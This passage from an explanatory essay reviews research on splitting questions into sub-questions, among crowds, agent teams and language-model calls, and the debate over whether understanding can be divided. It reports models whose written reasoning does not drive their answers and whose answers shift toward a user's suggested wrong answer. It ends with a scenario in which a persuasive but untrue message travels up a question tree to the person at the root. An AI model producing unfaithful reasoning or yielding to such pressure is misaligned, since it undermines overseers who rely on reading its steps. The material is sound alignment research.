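| Tagging facts | 3 to 15 facts, perhaps more | Short facts are quick to read and make more sense together |
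| Comparing locations | Three or four profiles, perhaps more | People judge likelihood better by comparison |
| Writing the final case | No clear benefit from more | Each writer saw only the winning profile |

Writing down facts was the weakest step. Crowds using an earlier version of the system had managed it with easy documents of 50 to 100 words and had solved simple and moderately difficult mysteries, but here even one 400-word report was too much. The step probably needs to be split further, but splitting the choice of documents further would make that step worse. A fixed rule such as "give everybody as little as possible" or "give everybody everything" would therefore be wrong for at least three of the five steps.

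Better reasoning did not always bring people closer to the truth. The correct answer, the Stock Exchange, was not among the remaining locations. People who compared all of those locations at once chose Springfield, Virginia, which is much further from the Stock Exchange than the apartment in Queens, but Li and colleagues found their reasoning more logical. One person noticed that some calls came from a Virginia area code and sensibly ruled out the alternatives, because one looked like somebody's home and two others had no direct link to the terrorists.

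These recommendations rest on little data. Each group worked through a single mystery, mostly once. In the group that saw everything, only three people rated the documents, and two of them gave throwaway explanations for all 15. That group kept all ten relevant documents, but it kept 14 of the 15 overall, which is about what would happen if most of the raters had said yes to everything. Keeping all the relevant ones is therefore poor evidence that context helped. The written explanations are more convincing, because they show people using one document to interpret another.

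### Was it the splitting or the people?

Many of the problems had nothing to do with splitting the task. Li and colleagues paid the equivalent of $7.25 an hour and accepted anyone whose previous employers had approved more than 90% of their work, which is a low bar. One person explained a rating with the word "goode". Three of the extra reports about the plot were copies of news articles about the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. When the researchers had 38 new people repeat the step of writing down facts and required at least two from each, most wrote exactly two, and the quality was no better.

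Other workers tried but made mistakes. One named "Sudan and Afghanistan" as a possible target, although a terrorist had only trained there. Workers who read about a fire in a carpet shop noted that someone had tossed a cigarette into a waste basket, but left out that the firemen had found cartons of C-4 explosives. These workers misread the document or weren't attentive enough, and a more skilled person would probably have avoided the same mistakes.

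The mistake over the alias had a different cause. Even three excellent analysts who each saw only the report about Devon Citopper would have rejected it, unless they habitually kept everything, because no amount of pay or training would have told them who he was. The solution is to show people more of the material or give them a way to ask questions.

Comparing the crowd's results with those of the group given ideal input helps to isolate inherited errors. People who wrote the final case from the ideal profile connected all six of its key facts into a coherent story, while those who started from the profile other workers had produced got one of the six. Both sets of writers came from the same website on the same terms, and Li and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent between ideal and crowd-made input at any step where they compared it. Time is a rough measure of effort,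 but the second set of writers seems to have done worse mainly because of the input they received.

Splitting the task is not solely to blame for this, since someone earlier in the chain had made the mistakes. But in a chain, the next person uses a misunderstanding as evidence, whereas an ordinary reader who misunderstands a report about carpets has one wrong belief, which the next report may correct.

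Workers who had to tag facts that earlier workers had written badly, with missing words or all in capital letters, gave meaningless explanations more often. Li and colleagues suspect that the poor input confused them about what to do. Asking for an explanation of every item in a large batch had a similar effect. So what looks like laziness may partly result from the design of the task.

Workers sometimes paid too much attention to the root question. In the first step, they had to judge whether a document contained anything related to the attack. One worker understood a report about how the terrorists may have raised their money, but rejected it because it contained nothing about the location. The worker knew what the investigation was for and answered the root question instead of the one on the screen. Telling answerers the purpose of their work can prevent mistakes like the committee's misleading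 totals, but it creates this risk.

Nobody in this study worked through the whole case alone with all 15 documents. Earlier research suggested that the mystery is hard even for one committed analyst, so splitting the work can't fully explain the crowd's failure to name the Exchange. As with Ought's relay, it is hard to say how much splitting the work hurt the result without knowing how well a single person would have done for the same money.

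### When the plan has to change

In the Knowledge Accelerator and the terrorist mystery, the researchers fixed the order of the steps beforehand. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argue that this is a serious limitation for complex work. They followed 22 workers in six online teams, each with a web development project and a workflow that divided it into tasks. They studied chat logs, survey answers, records of what people did, and the work itself.

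The workflows helped people coordinate, but in many cases they also stopped workers from changing the plan when the project did not go as its designer had expected. This happens often in building a website, because a decision about one page affects the others. Retelny and colleagues cite the view, from earlier research on organisations, that all sufficiently complex goals need open-ended adaptation. If that is right, systems that fix the steps beforehand may remain unable to handle complex work.

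These were case studies, so they show how workflows hindered teams but not how much better the same teams would have done without the workflows. The finding also applies only partly to a question tree. An answerer in a tree can read one answer before choosing the next sub-question, but can't change the question they were given or the questions given to others at the same level. If the member working out the cost learns that the operator leases vans only in groups of ten, the member estimating waiting times won't hear of it unless the chair sees why it matters and asks again.

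Bernstein (2017) presents a system that lets any member of an online organisation propose changes to its structure. It borrows from version control, which programmers use to track changes to shared code. A member copies the organisation's structure, edits the tasks, roles or teams, and submits the changes for review up the hierarchy. To test the system, the researchers recruited outside leaders, including a medical resident and a team that ran a storytelling podcast, whose open-ended goals had been out of reach for crowdsourcing. The arrangement gives up much of what makes a question tree attractive, because people can improve a plan only if they can see it and have time to understand it.

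A cheaper option is to let most workers do their tasks without seeing the larger one, and assign a few to look for faults. *Solving Mysteries with Crowds*, Tianyi Li's dissertation, calls this crowd auditing. An auditor goes through the whole chain of analyses, works out what went wrong, and writes new short tasks to repair it. With a tool Li built for this, even novices could identify the important problems. Like the inspection command in Ought's taxonomy, crowd auditing works best when one person can read everything, as an auditor could with these 15 documents.

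### Splitting a dispute on a shared map

Whether a country should grow crops for fuel is partly a matter of values, unlike the questions about drains and bomb plots, which have right answers. People who disagree about it usually won't agree on how to divide it either. Mark Klein, a researcher at MIT, built the Deliberatorium for questions like this. It is a website where a group builds an argument map, a tree of questions, possible answers, and arguments for and against each answer. Each point is supposed to appear only once. People who disagree with a point leave it alone and add their objection underneath. Moderators check that each contribution is in the right place and makes a single point before they certify it.

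The committee's map would have the question about vans at the top, and the answers would include "replace all the buses" and "replace only the quietest routes". Someone who had read about Wilson could, without being asked, add the shortage of drivers as an argument against replacing all the buses.

In *How to Harvest Collective Wisdom on Complex Problems*, Klein describes a field test at the University of Naples, where about 220 engineering students spent three weeks mapping the debate on biofuels in Italy. They posted more than 3,000 questions, ideas and arguments, and over 2,000 comments. Experts judged that the students, who knew little about biofuels beforehand, had covered the debate remarkably well, from the technology to its economic and political effects.

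The moderators certified roughly 1,900 of the posts, so more than a third never met the standard. Most people haven't practised putting a thought in the right place in a tree, and someone had to supply that skill, much as the requester did in Turkomatic. The students could also see the entire map, so we can infer little from the test about people who know only their own branch. It does suggest that a large group can split up a contested question without a single planner if everyone can look at the result and a few people keep it organized.

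But the map doesn't combine its arguments into an answer. Two readers can accept every argument on it and still reach opposite conclusions about biofuels because they care about different things. If the group voted on each point separately and derived a decision from the results, it could end up with the contradictory majorities that List and Pettit described.

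## Experiments with language models that split questions

Some of Ought's judges saw more than one step of the same argument, and experimenters can't make a person forget. Each new call to a language model starts from the text in its context and keeps nothing from earlier calls, so experimenters can control exactly what each answerer in a question tree sees. They can also change one sentence and run the tree again, or pay for a million answerers, where Ought had 22.

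Each call lacks only the contents of the other calls and can still use everything the model learned in training. A model answering a leaf question about bus fares may have no information about the committee, but it has been trained on a great deal of text about buses.

Most of these experiments also made splitting easier than it would be for a committee. In some, the researchers supplied the split, so they tested only whether models can carry out a plan. In others, a program could check every step. Mistakes are far easier to catch in a sum than in an argument about whether a longer wait is acceptable.

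### Early arithmetic and a person in the loop

EleutherAI, a group of AI researchers, had GPT-3 evaluate nested arithmetic expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, both in one go and in steps. Answering in one go, GPT-3 got 15% of the simplest expressions right and less than 2% of those with three levels of nesting. When it worked outwards from the innermost brackets and wrote down each intermediate expression, the figures rose to 66% and 17%. All the steps stayed in one context, so the model could always see the original expression and its earlier steps.

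A harder version used functions defined in terms of other functions. GPT-3 first listed the values it needed, then combined them. It got 22% right at the first level, compared with 3% when it answered directly, but less than 1% at the third. On word problems with five possible answers, worked examples barely helped, and GPT-3 scored about 22%, where guessing would score 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the examples left out the hard part, which is turning the story into a calculation.

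Partly for this reason, Ought kept a person involved in its 2023 work on iterated decomposition. The person helped split the tasks, and language models carried out the pieces.

### What separate contexts cost in accuracy

A model can write out sensible reasoning and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a system by reading its steps. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question across separate calls to the model makes its answer depend more on the reasoning. They used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude and 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

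One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out its steps and then picks an answer. In factored decomposition, it first writes sub-questions, such as when The Shins formed. It answers each one in a separate call that omits the original question, then answers the original question in a final call that includes all the sub-answers. In an intermediate method, the model writes and answers the sub-questions in a single context.

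Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the model's reasoning affected its answer by having it insert a mistake into one step, continue from there, and answer again. They also tried adding a user remark that suggested a wrong answer.

| | Step by step | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
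| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer, in percentage points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

With the same example questions but no written reasoning, the model was right 79.7% of the time. Answering sub-questions in separate contexts therefore kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from step-by-step reasoning. Part of the reason is that the model, like people, sometimes wrote sub-questions that no one could answer without seeing the original question, and then repeated them without fixing them.

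In return, the stated reasoning had much more influence on the answer. A call given only the question "When were The Shins formed?" can't be influenced by the answer the user hopes to hear. The final call still can be, which may explain why a wrong suggestion continued to cause some harm.

The result in the second row of the table is good for supervision but bad for reliability. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the steps are worth checking, but an accidental mistake at a leaf will also reach the root more often. Radhakrishnan and colleagues add that all such tests are indirect, because nobody can observe the model's real reasoning.

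### Where splitting overtakes a direct answer

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, had Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, do all the splitting itself. They told the model that it managed a few workers who would see neither the original problem nor one another's parts, so every sub-problem had to include all the necessary data. These instructions come close to a definition of factored cognition. The workers were further calls to the same model, and could split their parts again. A sub-problem could also refer to another's answer, in which case it waited for that answer.

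In the main test, the model had to take a given letter, such as the second, from each word in a list and join the letters together. For comparison, the model also answered directly many times and chose its most common answer, which used a similar amount of computation. Direct answering did as well or better on short lists. Splitting became better somewhere between 20 and 50 words when the instructions included examples of the same task, and between 10 and 20 words when the examples came from other tasks. In a second test, the model had to replace each word with its length and reverse the order, and splitting became better between five and seven words.

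Even when splitting beat a direct answer, it could still be wrong most of the time. On lists of 90 words, it gave the right answer 45% of the time with examples of the same task and 11% with general ones. With the general examples, every split was correct and the leaves were right 90% of the time. The merging steps were the least accurate, at 81%, even though they only had to join letters that other calls had already found.

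Splitting did at least take less computing time than the two direct methods. With examples of the same task, it took 10.5 hours for a hundred lists of 90 words, while the direct methods took about 26 and 310 hours, even though they ran on faster chips.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also prove that splitting a problem is worthwhile only if the chance of splitting it correctly, multiplied by the chance of merging the answers correctly, exceeds the chance of solving it directly. Suppose a model solves a problem directly 60% of the time, splits it correctly 90% of the time and merges the answers correctly 80% of the time. Even if every sub-answer is right, splitting then succeeds only 72% of the time. With two sub-questions, the model has to get each one right more than 91% of the time for splitting to beat a direct answer.

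The proof assumes that a wrong answer to any part always makes the final answer wrong. In practice, the model was invited to correct mistakes while merging the answers, and it sometimes did, usually by ignoring them and solving the whole problem itself. The model also chose how to split the problems in these tests, but it had little to decide, since the obvious way to divide a long list is into shorter lists.

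### A model that writes its own tree

A more flexible method lets the model write a program that does the splitting. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole input, which may be millions of words long, outside the model's context. The root model receives only the text's length, its beginning and instructions for opening parts of it. It then writes code that cuts up the text, calls other models on the pieces and stores their answers.

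The stored text works like one of Ought's pointers, because the model can pass it on without reading it. Time limits a person's branching factor, but a model that writes code can call a thousand helpers with a loop of a few lines.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four kinds of question. Some were about a large collection of program code, and others needed facts from several of 1,000 documents. The remaining two kinds required the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list, or to compare nearly every pair of entries. They used GPT-5, with a cheaper model as its helper, and Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model that anyone can download. Scores are out of 100:

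| | Program code | 1,000 documents | Every entry | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, code but no helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, directly | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code but no helpers | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
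| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The zeros are unsurprising, because the 1,000 documents contain at least six million tokens and GPT-5 could read only 272,000 at once, so it could not answer directly. Most of the gain on that test came from searching the text with code. Helpers added only three or four points, and an ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94.

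Helpers made more difference when the answer depended on nearly every entry. Classifying a question in the list by topic requires reading it, and a keyword search is a poor substitute. On the pairs task, which fitted easily into its context, GPT-5's score rose from 0.1 to 43.9 with code alone and to 76.0 with three levels of helpers. This is one of the clearest benefits of recursion in these experiments.

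Qwen3-Coder, the weaker model, did worse at depth 3 than at depth 1 on three of the four tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to write code with syntax errors, which become more likely with each added level.

Costs were usually modest but unpredictable. On the test that used every entry, answering directly with GPT-5 cost 14 cents a question, compared with 43 cents at depth 1 and $1.10 at depth 2. The standard deviation at depth 2 was $3.25 because a few runs went badly and kept making calls. The median run was cheaper than a direct answer.

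In these tests, programs checked only the final answers, not the sub-answers. But code could do much of the work of combining the sub-answers, without dropping a letter from a list of 90.

### The value of a hint

Another test by Zhang and colleagues bears more directly on who works out how to split a problem. They gave GPT-5.2 problems with many interdependent parts. The model answered first directly, then with code and helpers, and finally with code, helpers and written hints about how to divide such problems.

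| Problems solved | Directly | Own split | Split with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

Performance improved overall but fell sharply in two subjects. When GPT-5.2 had to decide for itself how to divide the mathematics problems, it solved about a fifth as many as it did without dividing them. With hints from people, it solved more than it did without dividing them. The model could evidently solve the pieces but lacked a good plan for dividing the problems.

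The comparison isn't perfect, because the model that answered directly didn't receive the hints, which might have helped it too. Some of the gains in logic and chess also probably come from being able to run code, which helps keep track of a chessboard whether or not the model splits the question.

Models can learn to split questions better. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 records of a larger model dividing up long texts. Its scores on the four original tests, which were unrelated to its training, rose by a median of 28%. GPT-5 also did better when its instructions included an example of a split, even one from a different task. People who split questions among themselves might benefit from the same kind of practice, but Ought's volunteers had little time for it.

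### Why seeing less can help

A short context gives a model less to read, but it may also change what the model learns. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small models from scratch on calculations that keep only the last digit of each result. In one example, a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. At every step, some models saw all the working so far, while others saw only the current sub-question and the answers it had received.

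Both kinds were almost perfect on new problems of the same length as those in training. The difference appeared on longer ones:

| Length of the working, compared with the training limit | Sees everything | Sees only the sub-question |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, upper half | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Up to 25% longer | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 25% to 50% longer | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| Three to five times as long | 10.1% | 92.4% |
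| More than five times as long | 9.7% | 76.4% |

By the end, the models that saw everything did about as well as guessing a digit. Yang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. If a number elsewhere in the working happens to match the answer throughout training, a model can learn to copy that number instead of calculating. Copying is simpler and fits every training example, but it fails when the rest of the working changes. A model that never sees the rest of the working can't learn to copy from it.

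This is a reason to limit what answerers see even when they have time to read more. A committee member who knows which way the chair is leaning might likewise report a waiting time that fits that view. But the researchers had built the problems in this experiment so that every sub-question contained everything needed to answer it. Seeing less would not have helped the committee member in charge of cost.

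### A million moves with no mistakes

Meyerson and colleagues split a task as finely as they could. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models in 2025 could write out a full solution for five or six discs, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but nearly always failed with more discs.

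Here the model chose each move in a separate call, which received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, it completed all the moves without an error. If each answer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and errors were independent, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect run, while a lead of three would give 99.9%.

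The errors were not quite independent, since the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues responded by discarding any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. They had noticed that both were signs of faulty reasoning, so repairing the format would have let bad answers into the vote.

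They also calculated that if each call made several moves, the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two long answers rarely match exactly. The smallest steps are therefore the cheapest for this puzzle. Small steps worked badly in the terrorist mystery, where workers who saw one document at a time threw out the only one about the Stock Exchange. A position on the pegs contains everything needed to choose the next move, but a worker needs other documents to judge whether a report about a man with a false name matters.

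Another weakness of isolated steps is that a call given only the current position can't detect an earlier call's mistake, so it will continue correctly from a wrong position. *LEAD* (2026) tests the same one-move-per-call arrangement on this puzzle and on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places, and aims to remove what it calls a "no-recovery bottleneck".

Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the split and the strategy, and a program of a few lines can solve the puzzle and check every move. They state that they tested execution, not insight. They also tried having models propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, where the answer is also easy to check.

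### Teams of agents

Language models that split questions now mostly work in teams of agents. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as a web search, looks at the result and decides what to do next. In a typical team, a lead agent divides the work among others and combines what they find. This setup is less strict than a question tree because agents may know the overall goal and message each other.

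*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) summarises some of the experience so far with teams of agents. When Anthropic described its multi-agent research system in June 2025, it reported that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways in which teams of agents can fail, which fall into three groups: poor instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Poor instructions also led to the town committee's misleading cost totals.

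Kim and colleagues then compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and the system simply put their results together. In the second, a coordinator directed the agents, and in the third, they discussed the problem as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with discussion. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although one was no longer available for two of the six tests.

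| Task | One agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Tasks on the command line | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all the tests was −0.3%, but the results differed in important ways from test to test. Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through the company's official filings and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and tended to spend little time on each.

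In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and making the wall. A team of three split the work, with one agent handling the recipe, another the inventory and the third the making. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three had nothing useful to do, and the messages between them used up effort the task needed.

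Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total number of rounds, but the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from the extra reading and writing. The losses are more convincing, because the teams did worse despite using more tokens. The letter-joining experiment is a fairer test of efficiency, and in it splitting did better on long lists with less computing time.

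Kim and colleagues report that teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that could check the work. These figures estimate how much extra work the failures caused, but the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification no longer helped to predict success.

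*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studies how team size affects software development by agents. It mentions three explanations for why adding agents stops helping: they repeat each other's work, they are too similar, and coordinating them takes more and more work. The first two would affect a committee of people less than they affect copies of one model, but coordination would be as much of a problem for both.

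### When a model should split at all

Kim and colleagues found that a team tends to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less to gain and the overhead of coordination remains. The threshold is a rough guide, since their formula accounts for little more than a third of the variation in results. Single agents had almost the same success rate in financial analysis as on the command line, yet using teams greatly improved results in financial analysis and mostly worsened them on the command line.

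They attribute the losses in Minecraft to steps that depend on one another. Dependence alone can't explain the losses, because splitting works for the Towers of Hanoi, where every move depends on the one before it. That puzzle's million moves are too many for one call, unlike the three turns in Minecraft, and a few numbers describe its position completely. Splitting seems to help when the task is too large for one context and a short message can hold everything each answerer needs. Long lists and separate company documents meet both conditions. The wall in Minecraft fails the first, and the report about the alias fails the second.

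An answerer in a question tree has to judge whether to split each question it receives. Qasim, Zhang and Rehman (2026), in *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts*, trained a small model to predict how hard a mathematics problem is, and split only the problems above a certain difficulty. On school problems, this method was 89.2% accurate and used an average of 921 tokens, while a method that split every problem in the same way was 87.9% accurate and used 1,987. The accuracy gap was wider on the easiest quarter of the problems, at 94.2% against 89.1%, so needless splitting probably caused mistakes as well as wasting tokens.

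When the model that solved the problems also had to estimate their difficulty, accuracy dropped to between 76% and 80%, well below the 87.5% it achieved by answering directly. It split easy problems too often. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a four-page draft about very small models, and larger models may estimate difficulty better. The finding fits the result with letters, where splitting short lists brought no benefit.

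Stronger models can do more without splitting, and they are also better at splitting the tasks that still need it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the advantage of teams shrank as models improved. The crossover at 20 to 50 words comes from one 2024 model, and a current model could probably handle a much longer list directly. But GPT-5 benefited from three levels of helpers on a task where Qwen3-Coder gained nothing from them.

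### From model calls to people

These results are better evidence of where a tree of people would fail than of where it would succeed. If a model writes a sub-question that a copy of itself can't understand, a person writing for a stranger is unlikely to find it easier. Tired volunteers will also drop letters when merging lists if calls to a single model do.

Successful results with language models are harder to apply to people. Ought's time limit keeps people from learning an unfamiliar field, but a language model has already been trained on text about most fields. When a tree of model calls answers a difficult question, each leaf call may already have had most of the expertise needed, so the experiment doesn't show that people without that expertise could answer it by working together.

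Models and people also split questions for different reasons. A model's answers get worse as its context fills up, sometimes long before the context is full, so splitting a text can help even when the model could have read it all at once. By contrast, a person who has read 15 reports may well be better at interpreting the sixteenth.

All the tests also had right answers. None required a tree of models to decide how many minutes of waiting a million dollars is worth, or to combine the views of members who disagree about it. Copies of a model could probably agree on a figure quite easily, but the town would learn very little from it about what Judith and Omar would accept.

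## The dispute over whether understanding can be divided

Nobody has used a question tree for anything like setting economic policy, so people who disagree about whether it could work mostly argue from comparisons. Critics compare the tree to a company, a bureaucracy or a room full of clerks, while defenders compare it to a scientific community or to one person with centuries to think. Much of the argument took place in the comments on two online essays, from 2018 and 2022.

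### Why companies might be bad at dividing thought

John Wentworth read Ought's relay as evidence against splitting problems, and in 2022 he made a wider case against the approach. He called it an uncharitable rant and warned that it gave his intuitions, and that his considered views were usually kinder. Its confident tone is therefore a poor guide to how sure he was.

Wentworth calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". Its defenders often say that real bureaucracies fail because of office politics, while copies of Hugh would all be trying to help. Wentworth replies that most bureaucrats are decent people who are also trying to help. He thinks their organisations do badly because coordination and clean interfaces are scarce. A clean interface is a place to divide a problem so that people on one side need to know little about the other. The question "What does the town pay for its buses each year?"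 seemed to provide one until the chair turned out to need the cost per rider. Wentworth's essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* applies the idea to refrigerator controls, markets and the departments of an organisation.

Wentworth expects a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law to write a worse contract together than a business owner who is also a legal expert. He has seen the same problem between product designers and programmers, and between mortgage salesmen and their customers. People have had money at stake in such problems for centuries and still have no general solution.

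These examples come from his own work, and he offers no measurements. He also sets a high standard. The lawyer and the owner presumably write a much better contract together than either would alone, and that is enough reason to divide the work when nobody has both kinds of knowledge.

One commenter suggested that the owner could study the relevant law for a year and then do as well as the expert. This would be impractical in ordinary life, but iterated amplification might make it practical. Somebody objected that iterated amplification simulates more people rather than giving one person more time. The first commenter conceded the point but still hoped that an enormous team of copies of the owner could match the expert. The two sides disagree about whether many people with a little time each can replace one person who has had time to learn.

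Wentworth cites the relay as confirmation. A participant told him that players spent their turns catching up on a mostly useless document until someone ignored it and solved the whole problem alone. Supposedly it was usually the same person. Wentworth concluded that the players had "utterly failed" to split the problems well. Goldhaber and Evans published a milder account, which reported chains that made real progress and drew only a tentative conclusion against the relay. Wentworth also remembers hearing in the summer of 2019 that the experiment was still to come, but the relay had ended in November 2018. He may be confusing it with one of Ought's later trials.

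Rohin Shah, now at Google DeepMind, had predicted much of this before anyone played. He thought ten minutes was hardly enough to explain a hard puzzle to the next person, and guessed one of the puzzles would need more than 1,500 players. Even so, he was more hopeful than Wentworth about trees of AI models, and the relay gave him no reason to change his mind.

Watching the players taught Goldhaber to decide, before working on part of a plan, what that part should return to whoever asked for it. This lesson is about designing interfaces, so he and Wentworth may agree on where the difficulty lies, even if they disagree about how hard it is to overcome.

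### Would it help if everyone wanted the same thing?

Wei Dai objected that economists attribute most inefficiency in firms and markets to conflicting interests. Employees, for example, have a reason to claim more credit than they deserve. Copies of one person have few such conflicts, so most of the inefficiency in these theories would disappear in HCH. Real institutions also have to limit how many people they use, while HCH can add any number of coordinators. Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought Wentworth had not explained why it would share the failures of companies.

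Wentworth answered that passing on information is hard even among people who share a goal. The start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked had plenty of coordination problems, even though hardly anyone was trying to game the system. Prices would be useful even in a group with a single goal, because each person can learn from them how much others need something.

Another commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates had spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that people could do as they liked if they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. This saved a great deal of negotiation. The housemates had trusted each other to be honest from the start, but they had lacked an easy way to find out how much a walk mattered to somebody else.

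Wei Dai accepted this, but pointed out that costly work isn't necessarily a problem for a tree with unlimited free labour. Companies have neither shared goals nor unlimited free labour, so studying them can't explain why having both would still not be enough.

Wentworth's best answer comes from a separate exchange, where he argues that some mental work can't be delegated. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud probably can't identify someone who can, and asking more copies of the same person doesn't help. If the root question doesn't express what the person asking it wants, nobody answering the subquestions can fix that.

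The other participant suggested that the person at the root could pass the question unchanged to something like a scientific community. Many teams would try different approaches and criticise each other, and more than 99% of the tree's work could go into catching mistakes. Wentworth replied that somebody would still have to know how to make the checking useful, and that watching the tree wouldn't reveal the questions nobody in it had asked. The other participant agreed that the method depends on many skills nobody has listed, and said this was why it includes a person.

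The argument about frauds seems too strong when the experts' claims can be tested. A chair who knows nothing about transport can ask two experts to predict next month's ridership and see who comes closer. The argument is much more convincing when the experts disagree about something nobody will be able to check for ten years.

Shah added that a tree of copies of one AI model can prepare better than a group of people can, because designing an elaborate way of working takes about the same effort for a thousand copies as for ten, while people would each have to learn it. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if so much depended on such preparation, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people first.

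Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about the effect of a group's size. If each question is split in two, then after 100 rounds of iterated amplification the model roughly imitates a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ answerers, or about 10³⁰. Shah thought such a group could use strategies no human organisation has. Wentworth said that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that he would need a reason to expect this to reverse at an enormous size.

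### What successful companies prove

Another commenter found it obvious that companies do split problems well. Start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator tend to sell for more when they have more employees, and nearly all that sold for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Very few companies of any kind bring in even $1 million a year per employee.

Wentworth granted that 100 people get more done in a month than one person, since they work 100 times as many hours. The test for factored cognition is whether they can do so without any one person handling a large part of the problem. He suspected that success leads to hiring more often than hiring leads to success. Instagram, for example, had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion.

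The commenter then wondered whether big companies, by definition, work on problems that can be split, since they would otherwise have no reason to hire so many people. If so, their existence shows that such problems are common and valuable, but it isn't evidence about the problems that companies avoid or leave to one person.

Someone else offered a rule of thumb, based on a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows roughly with the square root of its size, so 100 people do the work of ten. By that rule, seven people would do the work of about 2.6. The groups of seven in Aghayi and LaToza's experiment did more than twice that, but they were given good interfaces and didn't have to find them. Both results fit Wentworth's view that interfaces are the scarce part, and suggest that splitting can add fairly little work once somebody has found them.

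Wentworth accepts that some problems split well. He gives assembly lines and competitive markets as examples, and is more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But solving alignment with a question tree means splitting every part of the problem, and a single part that people can't split properly might spoil the result. For this argument to succeed, he would have to show that such a part exists and that even cooperative people with plenty of help and practice can't split it, which the example of a badly run company doesn't show.

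His opponents have more to prove, since they must show that people can find a good way to split an unfamiliar problem themselves and then combine the answers without anyone understanding the whole. An assembly line doesn't show this, because its designer knew what the finished product was and how the parts fit together.

### How a persuasive mistake could reach the root

Wentworth has another argument that doesn't depend on anyone being selfish or lazy. Suppose someone far down the tree sets the question aside, replies that the person at the root urgently needs to know something else, and gives a compelling argument. If the next person up also finds it compelling, they pass it on. Someone who receives two such messages has to choose between them, and passes up the one they find more compelling.

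If one answerer in 10,000 writes a message like this, a tree with 9,331 calls will contain about one, and Christiano's imagined tree of 1.1 billion people would contain about 111,000. The message that reaches the root may therefore be the most persuasive of a very large number, and being true helps a message only if its readers can tell that it is true.

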